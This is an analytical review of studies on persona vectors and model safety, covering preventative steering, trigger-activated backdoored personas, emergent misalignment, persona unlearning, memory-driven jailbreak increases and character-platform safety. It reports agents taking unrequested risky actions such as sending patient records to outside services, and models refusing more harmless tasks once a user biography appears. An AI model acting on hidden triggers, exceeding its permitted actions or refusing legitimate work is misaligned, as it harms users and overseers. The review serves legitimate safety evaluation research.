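The directions seem to form long before anyone trains a persona. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers extracted vectors from successive stages of the initial training of Apertus-8B, an open model. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy could mostly still steer the finished chat model, but early vectors for "evil" had almost no effect.

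A developer can use a persona vector against a trait in two ways:

at use: h′ = h − cv

during training: h′ = h + cv, with the vector removed afterwards

Here v is the persona vector and c the steering coefficient. The first formula steers the model away from the trait. The second, called preventative steering, steers it toward the trait during fine-tuning. Suppose a developer has to fine-tune a model on customer-service transcripts that contain a lot of flattery. Normally, training would reduce the model's errors by changing its weights until it flattered customers too. If adding the vector already makes the model flatter customers, there is less error for the weight changes to correct. When the developer removes the vector after training, most of the flattery should disappear.

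Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering in later experiments because it preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did not test its effect on refusals.

### Safety and trait scores under preventative steering

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* provides that test. The researchers fine-tuned three models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination and added the matching vector at one layer during training. They repeated the training at 13 coefficients from 0 to 3, where 0 means fine-tuning without the vector. The table shows how results changed between coefficients 0 and 3, and a dash marks a result the paper gives only in a chart.

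| Model and training data | ASR on HarmBench | StrongREJECT score | Unsafe compliance on XSTest | Trait score at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 61.0% → 22.0% | falls | – | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3% → 4.4% | falls to near 0 | levels off at 25–30% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 91.2% → 6.3% | falls to near 0 | levels off at 37–43% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 8.2% → 11.9% | – | 8.5% → 6.5% | 27.9% |
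| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 20% → 14% | 17% → 5% | rises slightly | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 48% → 48% | 67% → 61% | 42% → 59% | 76.4% |

Without the vector, trait scores after fine-tuning ranged from 89% to 100%. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly as the coefficient increased, and MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within a series. An evaluator who looked only at these measures would have seen the trait weaken without any harm to the model.

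The hallucination trait score did not reflect a large improvement in safety. Most of the fall in attack success rate (ASR) happened at coefficients up to 1.25, where the trait score was still above 96% on all three models. The researchers conclude that the vector acts more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. That comparison is uncertain because the two scales measure different things, and a score near its maximum may not show changes in how badly a model hallucinates.

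For sycophancy, evaluators relying on the trait score alone could have approved a less safe model. Llama's sycophancy score fell to 27.9%, the lowest of the six, while its ASR rose by 46% in relative terms. However, the published HarmBench percentages are all consistent with a test of 159 requests, which would mean that unsafe answers rose from 13 to 19. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and unsafe compliance on XSTest fell.

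The evidence from Qwen2.5-14B is stronger. Its sycophancy score improved, but its unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, or by about 34 answers if the team used all 200 unsafe prompts. The same model showed no change on HarmBench and a small improvement on StrongREJECT, so whether it became less safe depends on the benchmark. Part of the disagreement may arise because the XSTest judge labelled whether the model complied, while the other two judges assessed whether the answer was harmful.

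The choice of training data mattered more than the vector in the sycophancy runs. Without steering, Llama's ASR was 8% after training on sycophancy and 61% after training on hallucination. The figures were 20% and 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 48% and 91% for Qwen2.5-14B. Perhaps the hallucination examples teach a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline, and the vector supplies that tendency during training so the weights don't have to learn it. This would explain why preventative steering lowered ASR so much on the hallucination data, but the study did not test this idea.

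### What the study did not measure

The researchers also subtracted the vectors from the original models during inference, without fine-tuning. This pushed trait scores below 6% with coherence above 89%, except for hallucination on Llama, where coherence fell to 40% at the highest coefficient. By these two measures, inference-time steering looks far better than preventative steering. But they did not measure ASR, StrongREJECT score, unsafe compliance or MMLU for this method, and inference-time steering has made other chat models less safe.

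A coefficient of 0 at use is the original model, so the study has no safety results for the original models either. ASR was much higher after training on the hallucination data than after training on the sycophancy data, and the researchers infer from this that the hallucination data eroded refusals. The inference is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show how far either set of trained models moved from the originals. The 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B might be a full recovery or an improvement on the original.

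It might also come partly from false refusals. The team used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The safe prompts would have shown whether the steered models had begun to refuse harmless requests. MMLU can't show this because it is multiple choice. Each data point comes from a single training run, so small changes, such as the rise in Llama's hallucination-data ASR from 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 to 22.0% at 3, may not recur.

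A fuller version of the experiment would run the same safety tests, including the harmless requests, on five models: the original and the fine-tuned model, each with and without steering during use, and the model trained with preventative steering. Repeated training runs with random vectors of the same length would show whether the persona vector itself was responsible.

### Failures that appear only under certain conditions

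A trained persona can also stay hidden during an ordinary safety test. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write replies to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance in a malicious, sycophantic or hallucinating character. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the replies.

In one experiment, half of the 1,000 training examples began with a trigger (a fixed word or short phrase) and had replies in the bad character. The other half had no trigger and normal replies. The team tested the models on 100 harmful instructions and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave usable help. For the tests with the trigger, they also phrased the request to suit the character.

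| Model and trained character | Refusals without the trigger | ASR with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, malicious | 95% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophantic | 96% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucinating | 92% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, malicious | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophantic | 96% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucinating | 96% | 88% |

An evaluator who did not know the trigger would have passed all six models. Sending more plain harmful requests wouldn't help, because they wouldn't contain the trigger either.

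Su and colleagues planted these triggers on purpose, so the experiment shows what a malicious supplier could do rather than what happens by accident. In a second experiment, which is closer to an accident, they trained models on the character replies without a trigger and sent them harmful requests phrased to suit the character. ASR was 45% to 81%, compared with 0% or 1% for the original models under the same prompts. Training on the malicious character left MMLU scores almost unchanged, so a test of general ability would not have raised suspicion.

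Evaluators therefore need prompts that match the trained persona, in addition to standard harmful requests. If they can see the training data, they should also check it before testing the model. Su and colleagues found that a model tended to express the "evil" trait more strongly after training on examples that moved its activations further along the "evil" persona vector. This correlation could at least help an evaluator choose which examples to read first.

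### The same data with a different training method

The training method can affect whether a bad persona spreads beyond the subject of its training data. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied emergent misalignment by training Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and asking it eight questions unrelated to code. With the same examples, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after low-rank adaptation (LoRA), but only 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

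LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions its changes to the weights can use. In a separate series, misaligned answers became rarer as the rank increased:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank (LoRA) update has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a harmful persona that the model already represents and that happens to write bad code. Full fine-tuning has room for the separate skill. The activations fit this account, since LoRA moved them toward the persona direction (cosine 0.17 at rank 1) and full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it (−0.10).

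An alternative explanation is that answering everything in code hid the fully fine-tuned models' misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by prompting the coding version of the model to reason in words first. The share of answers in prose rose to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

Full fine-tuning isn't generally safer, however. It produced misaligned answers 22% of the time when the training data were bad medical advice, compared with 1% for good medical advice. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code also depended on model size. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every LoRA rank. Su and colleagues found almost no misalignment after training Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on incorrect advice, though with different data. A safety result therefore applies to one combination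 of model, data and training method. A developer who tests a fully fine-tuned version and then releases a LoRA version needs to test the LoRA version too.

Steering during training can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the harmful persona while training it on bad medical advice, and the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Random vectors of the same size caused no increase. The reasoning behind preventative steering predicts this result. When a vector suppresses a trait during training, the weights change to produce more of it, and that change remains after the vector is removed.

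Removing the persona component entirely worked better in Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf deleted a small set of persona directions from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B throughout training, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. The two experiments' results may differ because the weights can compensate for a fixed push, whereas deletion removes whatever they add along those directions. But the deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may not suit a developer who needs the model to learn from that data.

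### Training a persona that makes a model safer

The same methods can install a cautious persona. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, invented an honest, kind and polite character and had a language model answer personality and values questionnaires in that role. They rewrote many of the questions as everyday situations, such as meeting new neighbours, and added a small number of refusals in character. They fine-tuned six models on the resulting data. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary conversations with a similar share of standard refusals.

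The table gives the average ASR over five tests, and then over three prefilling tests, which forced the answer to begin with words of agreement. Prefilling exposes models whose safety depends on opening with a refusal. The first four models had no earlier training as chat assistants.

| Model | Standard training | Safe role | Standard training, prefilled | Safe role, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
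| Gemma2-2B | 7.7% | 1.8% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.3% | 8.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| LRC-4B | 22.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

The safe role clearly helped the first four models against prefilling, but the results were mixed for the two that already had chat training. It made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more vulnerable to prefilling than it was before any of this training, when its prefilled ASR was 22.5%. Most products start from a chat model, so these two rows are more relevant to a developer who wants to add a safe persona.

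Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, used even less data. They took 66 statements from personality questionnaires and, by default, trained models to reject undesirable ones such as "I insult people". At each step, an automatic adversary altered the model's activations to make it agree, and training then adjusted the weights to make it disagree anyway:

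minimize over θ: max over δ of loss(f(x) + δ)

Here x is the statement, f(x) is the model's internal representation of it, δ is the adversary's size-limited change, and θ is the model's weights.

On Qwen3-8B, ASR fell to nearly zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak, although the training data never mentioned dangerous requests. The statements covered conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward conscientiousness and agreeableness had produced the highest ASR in the 25-personality study, whereas this training lowered ASR on the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A trait's effect on safety therefore depends heavily on how the developer instills it.

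The trained Qwen model refused 66% of the harmless but alarming prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench, up from 53% before training. A model trained with a standard adversarial method refused 99% at a comparable attack success rate, so the new method increases unnecessary refusals much less, though it still increases them. Since every default training example ends with the same sentence of disagreement, the model may have partly learned to disagree rather than to be agreeable or conscientious. Merzouk and colleagues also stopped training when general ability was about to decline, and a developer applying the method to another model would have to find that point again.

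### Whether an unlearned persona comes back

Instead of adding a safe persona, a developer can try to remove a bad one. Persona unlearning changes the weights so that a model can no longer easily take on a persona, even when a prompt asks for it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, built a benchmark with six models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. A judge rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the persona, and the forgetting score is:

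forgetting = 25 × (4 − average rating)

A score of 100 means the persona never appears. The benchmark also scores answer quality, the model's general ability, and whether the model can still express a desirable opposite persona, such as a respectful one instead of an impolite one.

These extra measures are necessary because a model can get a high forgetting score when its output is simply broken. When Li, Shi and colleagues applied two existing unlearning methods to the impolite persona on Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting scores rose to 73.7 and 75.0, but quality scores were about 1 out of 100, and the judge could rate only 19 and 3 of the 250 answers, respectively. A third method made the model less likely to reproduce the specific impolite answers in the test's reference set, but its forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because the model was still impolite in other words.

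The team's own method trains the model until prompts for the bad persona produce activations no further along the persona vector than prompts for the desirable opposite. It also keeps the rest of the activation close to that of the opposite persona, so that the model can still answer sensibly. On Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting scores for four of the personas rose to between 93.6 and 100, while general ability fell from 68.7 to between 63.8 and 65.8. On Gemma-4-12B, the sycophantic and hallucinating personas were harder to remove, with scores of 77.9 and 75.5.

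Li, Shi and colleagues then tested whether the personas could be brought back in the unlearned Llama models. For each of 50 questions, another language model made five successive attempts to restore the persona, and the team kept the most successful attempt. The forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination. By the formula, a score of 75.5 is an average rating of about 1 out of 4. That could mean a trace of sycophancy in every answer or the full persona in a quarter of them, and a developer would need to know which. The impolite and apathetic personas hardly returned, with scores of 100 and 99, and the evil persona scored 91.5.

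Five-turn conversations brought back less of the suppressed behavior. Sycophancy scores stayed at 94.5 or above, and hallucination scores at 86.5 or above. The impolite persona also stayed suppressed when the team translated the prompts into Chinese, French, Spanish and German.

All three pressure tests work through prompts. Someone with the weights can also steer or retrain the model, and Nadaf's results are a reason to test for this. The tendency to misbehave remained in misaligned models after three different edits to their weights. In the clearest case, misbehavior reappeared at the same steering strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the persona component had re-formed within the directions the edit had cleared.

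A high forgetting score also isn't a safety result, because none of the benchmark's four measures uses harmful requests.

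## Personas in agents and assistants that remember the user

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web search, a database or a command line, to finish a task in several steps. A persona can change what an agent does as well as what it writes, but a test that scores single answers will miss a wrong command or a leaked file. Many personal assistants store facts about the user and add them to later prompts, so the model always has a persona of the user. Most safety tests leave this persona out.

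### Roles that change how well an agent works

In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B 23 personas based on gender, race and region of origin, religion, and profession. The agents did chores in a simulated home, shopped online, played a competitive card game, ran commands on an operating system and queried a database. None of these tasks were related to the personas.

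A two-turn prefix before the task introduced each persona. A user message assigned the model a role, and a prewritten assistant reply agreed and offered to help. The baseline had no prefix. The largest changes occurred in the card game.

| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
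| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The largest fall, 26.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 as someone from Africa, is more than a third of the baseline score. But 17 of the 18 scores fell, by an average of 11 to 16 points depending on the model, so the prefix itself may have made the agents perform worse. The study did not test a neutral role in the same two turns, which would have measured that effect. The prefix is less likely to explain the differences between personas, because it was the same for all of them. Those differences span 12 points on GPT-4o-mini and 32 on DeepSeek-V3, although the paper gives no significance tests.

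The pattern also differs between models. The White persona had the highest score on DeepSeek-V3 and the lowest on Qwen3-235B. A Christian persona cut DeepSeek-V3's score to 48.5 but slightly improved GPT-4o-mini's play. An evaluator therefore can't use one model's results to predict which personas will hurt performance on another.

Cao, Sun and Yue see human stereotypes in some of the results. GPT-4o-mini completed 88% as many chores as its baseline with a male persona, 108% with a female one and 112% with a non-binary one. The published chore scores are all multiples of two, which suggests a set of 50 chores, so the baseline of 52% would be 26 chores. The model would then have completed three fewer with the male persona, two more with the female one and three more with the non-binary one. Such small differences are weak evidence of a stereotype. On the operating-system and database tasks,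 scores usually changed by no more than 5 points.

These results concern reliability rather than harm, since no task asked for anything dangerous. They still matter for safety tests because an agent that has become worse at its tasks may also fail to complete harmful ones, which would lower its harm score even though the agent is no more cautious.

### Risky actions without a harmful request

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested whether agents do harm when nobody asks them to. Each scenario gives the agent a job, a situation with some pressure in it, a set of tools and at least one safe way to finish. In one example, the agent summarises patient records while ambulances keep arriving, and one of its tools could send the records to an outside service for faster processing. The agent can make up to ten tool calls. GPT-4o then reads the full record of its reasoning and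 actions and applies two measures:

risky action induced rate (RAIR) = scenarios where the agent takes the risky action ÷ all scenarios

risky action considered rate (RACR) = scenarios where it considers the action in its reasoning ÷ all scenarios

Across 21 models, the average rate was 20.9% for taking the action and 24.8% for considering it. The second rate includes the first, since an agent normally considers an action before taking it.

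For the persona experiment, the team gave GPT-4.1 eight ordinary personas, in four contrasting pairs, and tested each on 400 scenarios. None of the personas mentioned harmful intent.

| Safer persona / riskier persona | RAIR | RACR |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse / risk-tolerant | 17.00% / 25.75% | 20.75% / 28.75% |
| Public-first / self-first | 17.00% / 21.75% | 19.25% / 23.75% |
| Long-term / short-term | 17.25% / 20.00% | 20.25% / 22.75% |
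| Meticulous / flexible | 19.25% / 19.50% | 22.00% / 22.50% |
| Average of the four pairs | 17.62% / 21.75% | 20.56% / 24.43% |
| No persona | 20.00% | 23.00% |

More than half of the average gap in RAIR comes from the pair that differs in attitude to risk. The risk-tolerant agent took the risky action in 103 scenarios and the risk-averse agent in 68, or about one in six. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p is about 0.003 in a simple comparison of two proportions). The meticulous and flexible agents differed by one scenario. Changing only the sampling settings moved RAIR between 18.5% and 20.5%, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of a persona effect.

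To check GPT-4o's judgments, people labelled 60 runs from three models. They agreed with GPT-4o on 95% of the labels for risky actions taken and 97% for risky actions considered. Overall agreement was 87%, apparently counting a run as a match only if every label agreed, including the one for whether the agent finished its task. Percentage agreement is again a generous measure, because if a fifth of runs contained a risky action, a judge that never reported one would still score about 80%. There are also no separate figures for each persona, so GPT-4o may be labelling risk-tolerant agents more harshly.

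Chen, Su and colleagues also found that questioning GPT-4.1 about a risky action understated how often it would take that action. The model approved of the action in 3.25% of cases when asked whether it was ethical, and chose it over a safe one in 13.5%. When the model had to act, it took the risky action in 20% of scenarios.

Llama Guard 4, an output filter, did no better than the question about ethics. It flagged six of the 400 runs without a persona, and only one of those six was among the 80 that GPT-4o had labelled risky. A content classifier could be missing unauthorised uploads because they may involve no harmful text.

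Average rates can also hide new failures. A general safety instruction lowered RAIR from 20% to 17%, removing about 8 points of risky runs but adding 5 points of new ones. Some outcomes would change even without the instruction, because the model samples its words at random. An evaluator who adds a persona should compare the runs scenario by scenario and repeat the baseline to see how many outcomes change by chance.

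### Early evidence on who is asking

A model's responses can also depend on the user's persona. An early study, *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan et al., 2024), tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, which is now several generations old. Llama refused the blatantly harmful requests in AdvBench, so the team had another model make them less obvious and kept 100 for the test. Without any information about the user, Llama answered or began to answer 39% of these requests.

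The team then gave Llama a user who was, for example, altruistic, curious, selfish or law-breaking. They either placed about 100 first-person statements before the request or steered the model's activations toward or away from the trait. With written statements, most antisocial users received more refusals, and only the curious user received clearly more answers. Steering had larger effects. The model answered 52% of the requests when the team steered it away from seeing its user as selfish, while steering directly against refusal raised the answer rate by only about 3 percentage points.

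The comparison between steering and prompting isn't quite fair, because putting a hundred statements of good character before a request looks odd. About a tenth of the rewritten requests turned out to be harmless, and the written personas tended to make Llama refuse those too, while steering mostly affected the harmful ones.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also had Llama describe its own internal representation of a request. When they steered the model away from a selfish user persona, it attributed innocent motives to the user. For instance, it described a request for misinformation as a request for a fictional study meant to make readers think critically. This suggests that the user's persona changed how the model interpreted the request, as well as how readily it refused.

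Unsafe content could also remain inside the model when its answer was safe. The team produced answers from earlier layers, skipping the later ones. No single layer answered more than 40% of requests, about the same as the complete model, but 55% were answered by at least one layer. So for at least 16 of the 100 requests, the complete model refused but an earlier layer answered. Ordinary users can't reach those layers, so this matters mainly for models with public weights.

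All these rates measure how often the model was willing to answer, not whether its answers were harmful. Human raters agreed only weakly about which answers counted (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small differences between personas are unreliable.

### A short biography makes some agents refuse more

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) gave newer tool-using models a user persona and tested them on 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. In one setup, the user's message began with a few lines about working as a project coordinator and enjoying films and travel. A second setup added a sentence disclosing a mental health condition.

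| Tasks refused | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmful | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harmless | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2, harmful | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |

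A test with only harmful tasks would show a small improvement in safety for Opus. On harmless tasks, however, Opus's refusal rate was 18 percentage points higher for a user who had disclosed a condition, and its average score fell from 59.5% to 44.6%. The extra caution also gave little protection against attack. With a simple jailbreak, DeepSeek 3.2 refused nothing in any of the three test conditions.

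More than half of Opus's extra refusals appeared with the ordinary biography, before any mention of health. Without that middle condition, an evaluator would have attributed all of them to the disclosure. The disclosure's own effect was modest and often not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a smaller test on three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect. Yildirim therefore doesn't claim that stigma is the cause. A safety filter that reacts to certain words is another possible explanation.

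### Memories that make an assistant less safe

Stored memories had the opposite effect in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* by Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026). The team loaded five memory systems with invented conversation histories for ten users, covering everyday subjects such as hobbies, work and travel plans. For each of 750 harmful requests, the system retrieved three memories and added them to the prompt. The baseline used the same prompt without information about the user.

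| Model | ASR without memory | ASR with memory, across the five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The attack success rate (ASR) rose for every combination of model and memory system. An automatic classifier labelled the answers and agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160. The annotators didn't know which model or condition an answer came from.

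Some memory systems also keep a profile of the user's personality. On GPT-4o-mini, the only model in this comparison, adding the profile to memory raised ASR from 28.1% to 33.6% in LDAgent and from 28.7% to 35.4% in MemOS. Guo and colleagues describe the increase as about 7%, but the rises are 5.5 and 6.7 percentage points, or 20% and 23% relative to memory alone. For requests about self-harm, the profile raised ASR in MemOS from 21.8% to 33.0%.

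The profile also makes the prompt longer, which could account for some of its effect. Raising the number of memories from three to ten increased ASR by about 3 points in both systems. The profile increased it by more than that, so length alone is unlikely to explain the effect, but a profile of irrelevant facts would have tested this directly.

Guo and colleagues call the failure "intent legitimation" and argue that the memories make a harmful request look like a reasonable part of the user's life, so the model answers it. To test this, they added conversations about themes such as loneliness or money trouble. The attack success rate rose mainly for the kinds of request that matched the theme, as expected under their explanation.

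Their published examples fit this explanation less well. When one user asked for a way to end her life, most of the memories concerned hiking, dogs and general encouragement, none of which gives a reason to answer. Perhaps friendly personal details make a model more accommodating regardless of topic. An evaluator could test this by giving the assistant a different user's memories. If ASR rose by the same amount, the match between memory and request couldn't be the cause.

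The risk also depends on the user. The team wrote a second set of harmful requests based on each user's life. Without memory, Qwen3-235B was at least as safe on these as on the first set. With MemOS, its ASR rose from 15.8% to 40.8% for Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally, but only from 6.6% to 15.9% for Evan, whose conversations were mostly routine. Averaging over users would hide this difference, though part of it may be due to the requests, which also differed between users.

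The biography study seems to contradict these results. The choice of models can't explain this, because both studies tested DeepSeek 3.2. A biography lowered the model's harm score on agent tasks from 38.9% to 32.1%, while memories at least doubled its ASR in conversation. The studies used different requests, forms of user information and definitions of harm. A safety result for one kind of personalisation therefore doesn't carry over to another, even on the same model.

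As a remedy, Guo and colleagues had the assistant look for memories that might make a request seem acceptable, then add a safety reminder to the prompt. On GPT-4o-mini with MemOS, this lowered ASR from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the rate without memory. The assistant's ability to answer questions about past conversations stayed about the same with MemOS but fell considerably with another system, A-Mem. The team didn't measure false refusals. Because the reminder treats expressions of distress as grounds for refusal, the assistant might refuse a lonely user who has said nothing dangerous.

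Memory can also cause failures that don't involve a harmful request. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for leakage, where the model brings a stored fact into a conversation where it doesn't belong, and sycophancy, where stored views lead the model to reinforce the user's biases. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. The test cases were designed to expose these problems, so the rates don't estimate how often the failures occur in normal use.

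### When the answer should depend on the user

One objection to these tests is that answers should change with the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives two examples of advice that scored 5 out of 7 for safety when the judge knew nothing about the user, but 2 or 3 when the judge saw the user's circumstances. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. By that definition, a model that ignores its user's persona will be unsafe for some people. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, however, argue that whether a model answers a dangerous request shouldn't depend on who the user is.

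These positions are compatible if they apply to different requests. Test designers can separate them by deciding in advance what the user's profile should change.

| Request | What the profile should change | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful whoever asks, such as how to forge a prescription | Nothing about whether the model helps | The model helps once it has the memories |
| Harmless whoever asks, such as a project timetable | Details and tone | Refusals rise |
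| Safe for most people but risky for this user, such as a fasting plan for someone with an eating disorder | The answer becomes more careful | The model gives its standard answer |

Some requests don't fit the table because a profile can make them look legitimate. A nurse may have good reason to ask which dose of a drug is fatal, but a stored memory doesn't prove that the user is a nurse. The developer has to choose a policy for such requests, and evaluators can then test whether the model follows it.

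Context could reasonably matter for some of the harmful requests in the memory study. One is for the best way to get someone fired, and a user with an abusive manager might have good reasons to ask. Some of the increase in ASR could therefore be legitimate adaptation. For one user, Guo and colleagues also used the blatantly harmful requests in AdvBench, and ASR rose from 1.4% to 5.8%, a smaller increase but one that is much harder to justify as adaptation.

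The comparison should also include irrelevant information about the user. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a person who prefers coffee to tea, and Yildirim used the ordinary biography. For requests that are harmful whoever asks, an evaluator can then calculate:

lost safety = ASR with relevant memories − ASR with irrelevant memories of the same length

The evaluator should also report how much the risk rises between having no memories and having irrelevant ones, because users face that increase too. When a request's risk depends on the user, the profile needs to describe both the person and their situation. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of models that also take images, combines attributes such as age or disability with settings such as a medical or financial decision, and compares the results with those from a version without context.

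Each answer then needs two labels. One judge, who can't see the profile, decides whether the answer would help someone do harm. A second judge, who can see it, decides whether the answer is safe for this user. The model has lost safety if a refusal turns into harmful help, however well the answer suits the user. If the answer stays harmless by the first label and improves by the second, the model has adapted. The second label should give credit for careful help as well as refusals. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* requires a refusal in its definition of user-specific safety, but a user with an eating disorder may be better served by a gentle alternative to the fasting plan. Hiding the profile from the first judge also keeps the memories from biasing that judge the way they bias the model.

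## Character and companion services

People usually meet a persona through a service whose operator may have added its own training, instructions and filters to the model. On character platforms such as Character.AI, users also write characters and publish them for other people to chat with. Companion apps such as Replika usually offer a single character for a lasting relationship. A safety test of the underlying model alone does not cover these characters or the operator's changes.

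### Sixteen platforms tested from the outside

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 character platforms through the chat windows that users see. On each platform, they selected about 100 of the most popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing, for a total of 3,200. They asked each character 50 questions from the harder part of SALAD-Bench, a benchmark with 16 categories of harm, so that each group of 100 characters covered all 5,000 test questions. MD-Judge, the benchmark's classifier, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the team counted ratings of 3 or more as unsafe.

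The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Joyland had the highest rate, at about 80%, and LoveScape the lowest, at just under 39%. All ten general-purpose models were below 25%. Some of the largest gaps were on questions that invite unfair portrayals of groups or false beliefs, where the general-purpose models' rates were close to zero and the median platform's was about 60%. Characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content failed on 46% of the questions about it.

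The method may have exaggerated the gap. The team asked each question twice in a row and judged the two answers together, because some platforms cut answers short and some characters always open with a fixed line. This gave each character two chances to produce something unsafe, and it is unclear from the paper whether the general-purpose models also had two. If they had only one, a second independent attempt would raise their rate to about 32%, still half the platforms' rate.

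Wei and colleagues labelled 500 answers themselves, and their published accuracy figures imply that MD-Judge caught 244 of the 276 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 42 of the 224 safe ones as unsafe. Correcting for these errors raises the platforms' unsafe rate only from 65% to about 67%. The same correction puts the general-purpose models' rate slightly below zero, which is impossible, so MD-Judge probably mislabels a smaller share of their safe answers. The platforms are clearly less safe on these questions, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

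### What a whole-service test adds and hides

A whole-service test measures what users receive, including the effects of role-play fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals, and of filters that block or retract messages. Wei and colleagues counted blocked and retracted messages as refusals. Even so, most of the characters' safe answers were not refusals, and refusals made up a smaller share of safe answers on the platforms than in the general-purpose models.

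The test can't show why a service fails. The general-purpose models had no character to play, and some platforms don't disclose which model they use. The gap of 47 percentage points therefore combines the effects of the persona, the model, its training, the hidden instructions and the filters. Each platform took about a week to test, and a company could change its model during that week or soon afterwards without announcing it. A filter can also hide a model's unsafe responses, which users would see if the company relaxed the filter.

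Outside evaluators could separate some of these causes by creating their own characters, which most of these platforms allow. They could create the same three characters on every platform, one with a neutral description, one villain and one tutor. Comparing the villain with the neutral character on one platform would measure the persona's effect there, and comparing the neutral characters across platforms would show how the services differ. Some platforms let users choose the model, so evaluators could also change the model while keeping the character the same.

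The choice of characters also affects the result. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* used two neutral companions on Character.AI and avoided characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" that could have inflated the harm rate. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI*, found that most of the site's public characters were relatively benign fan fiction, but they could not study private ones.

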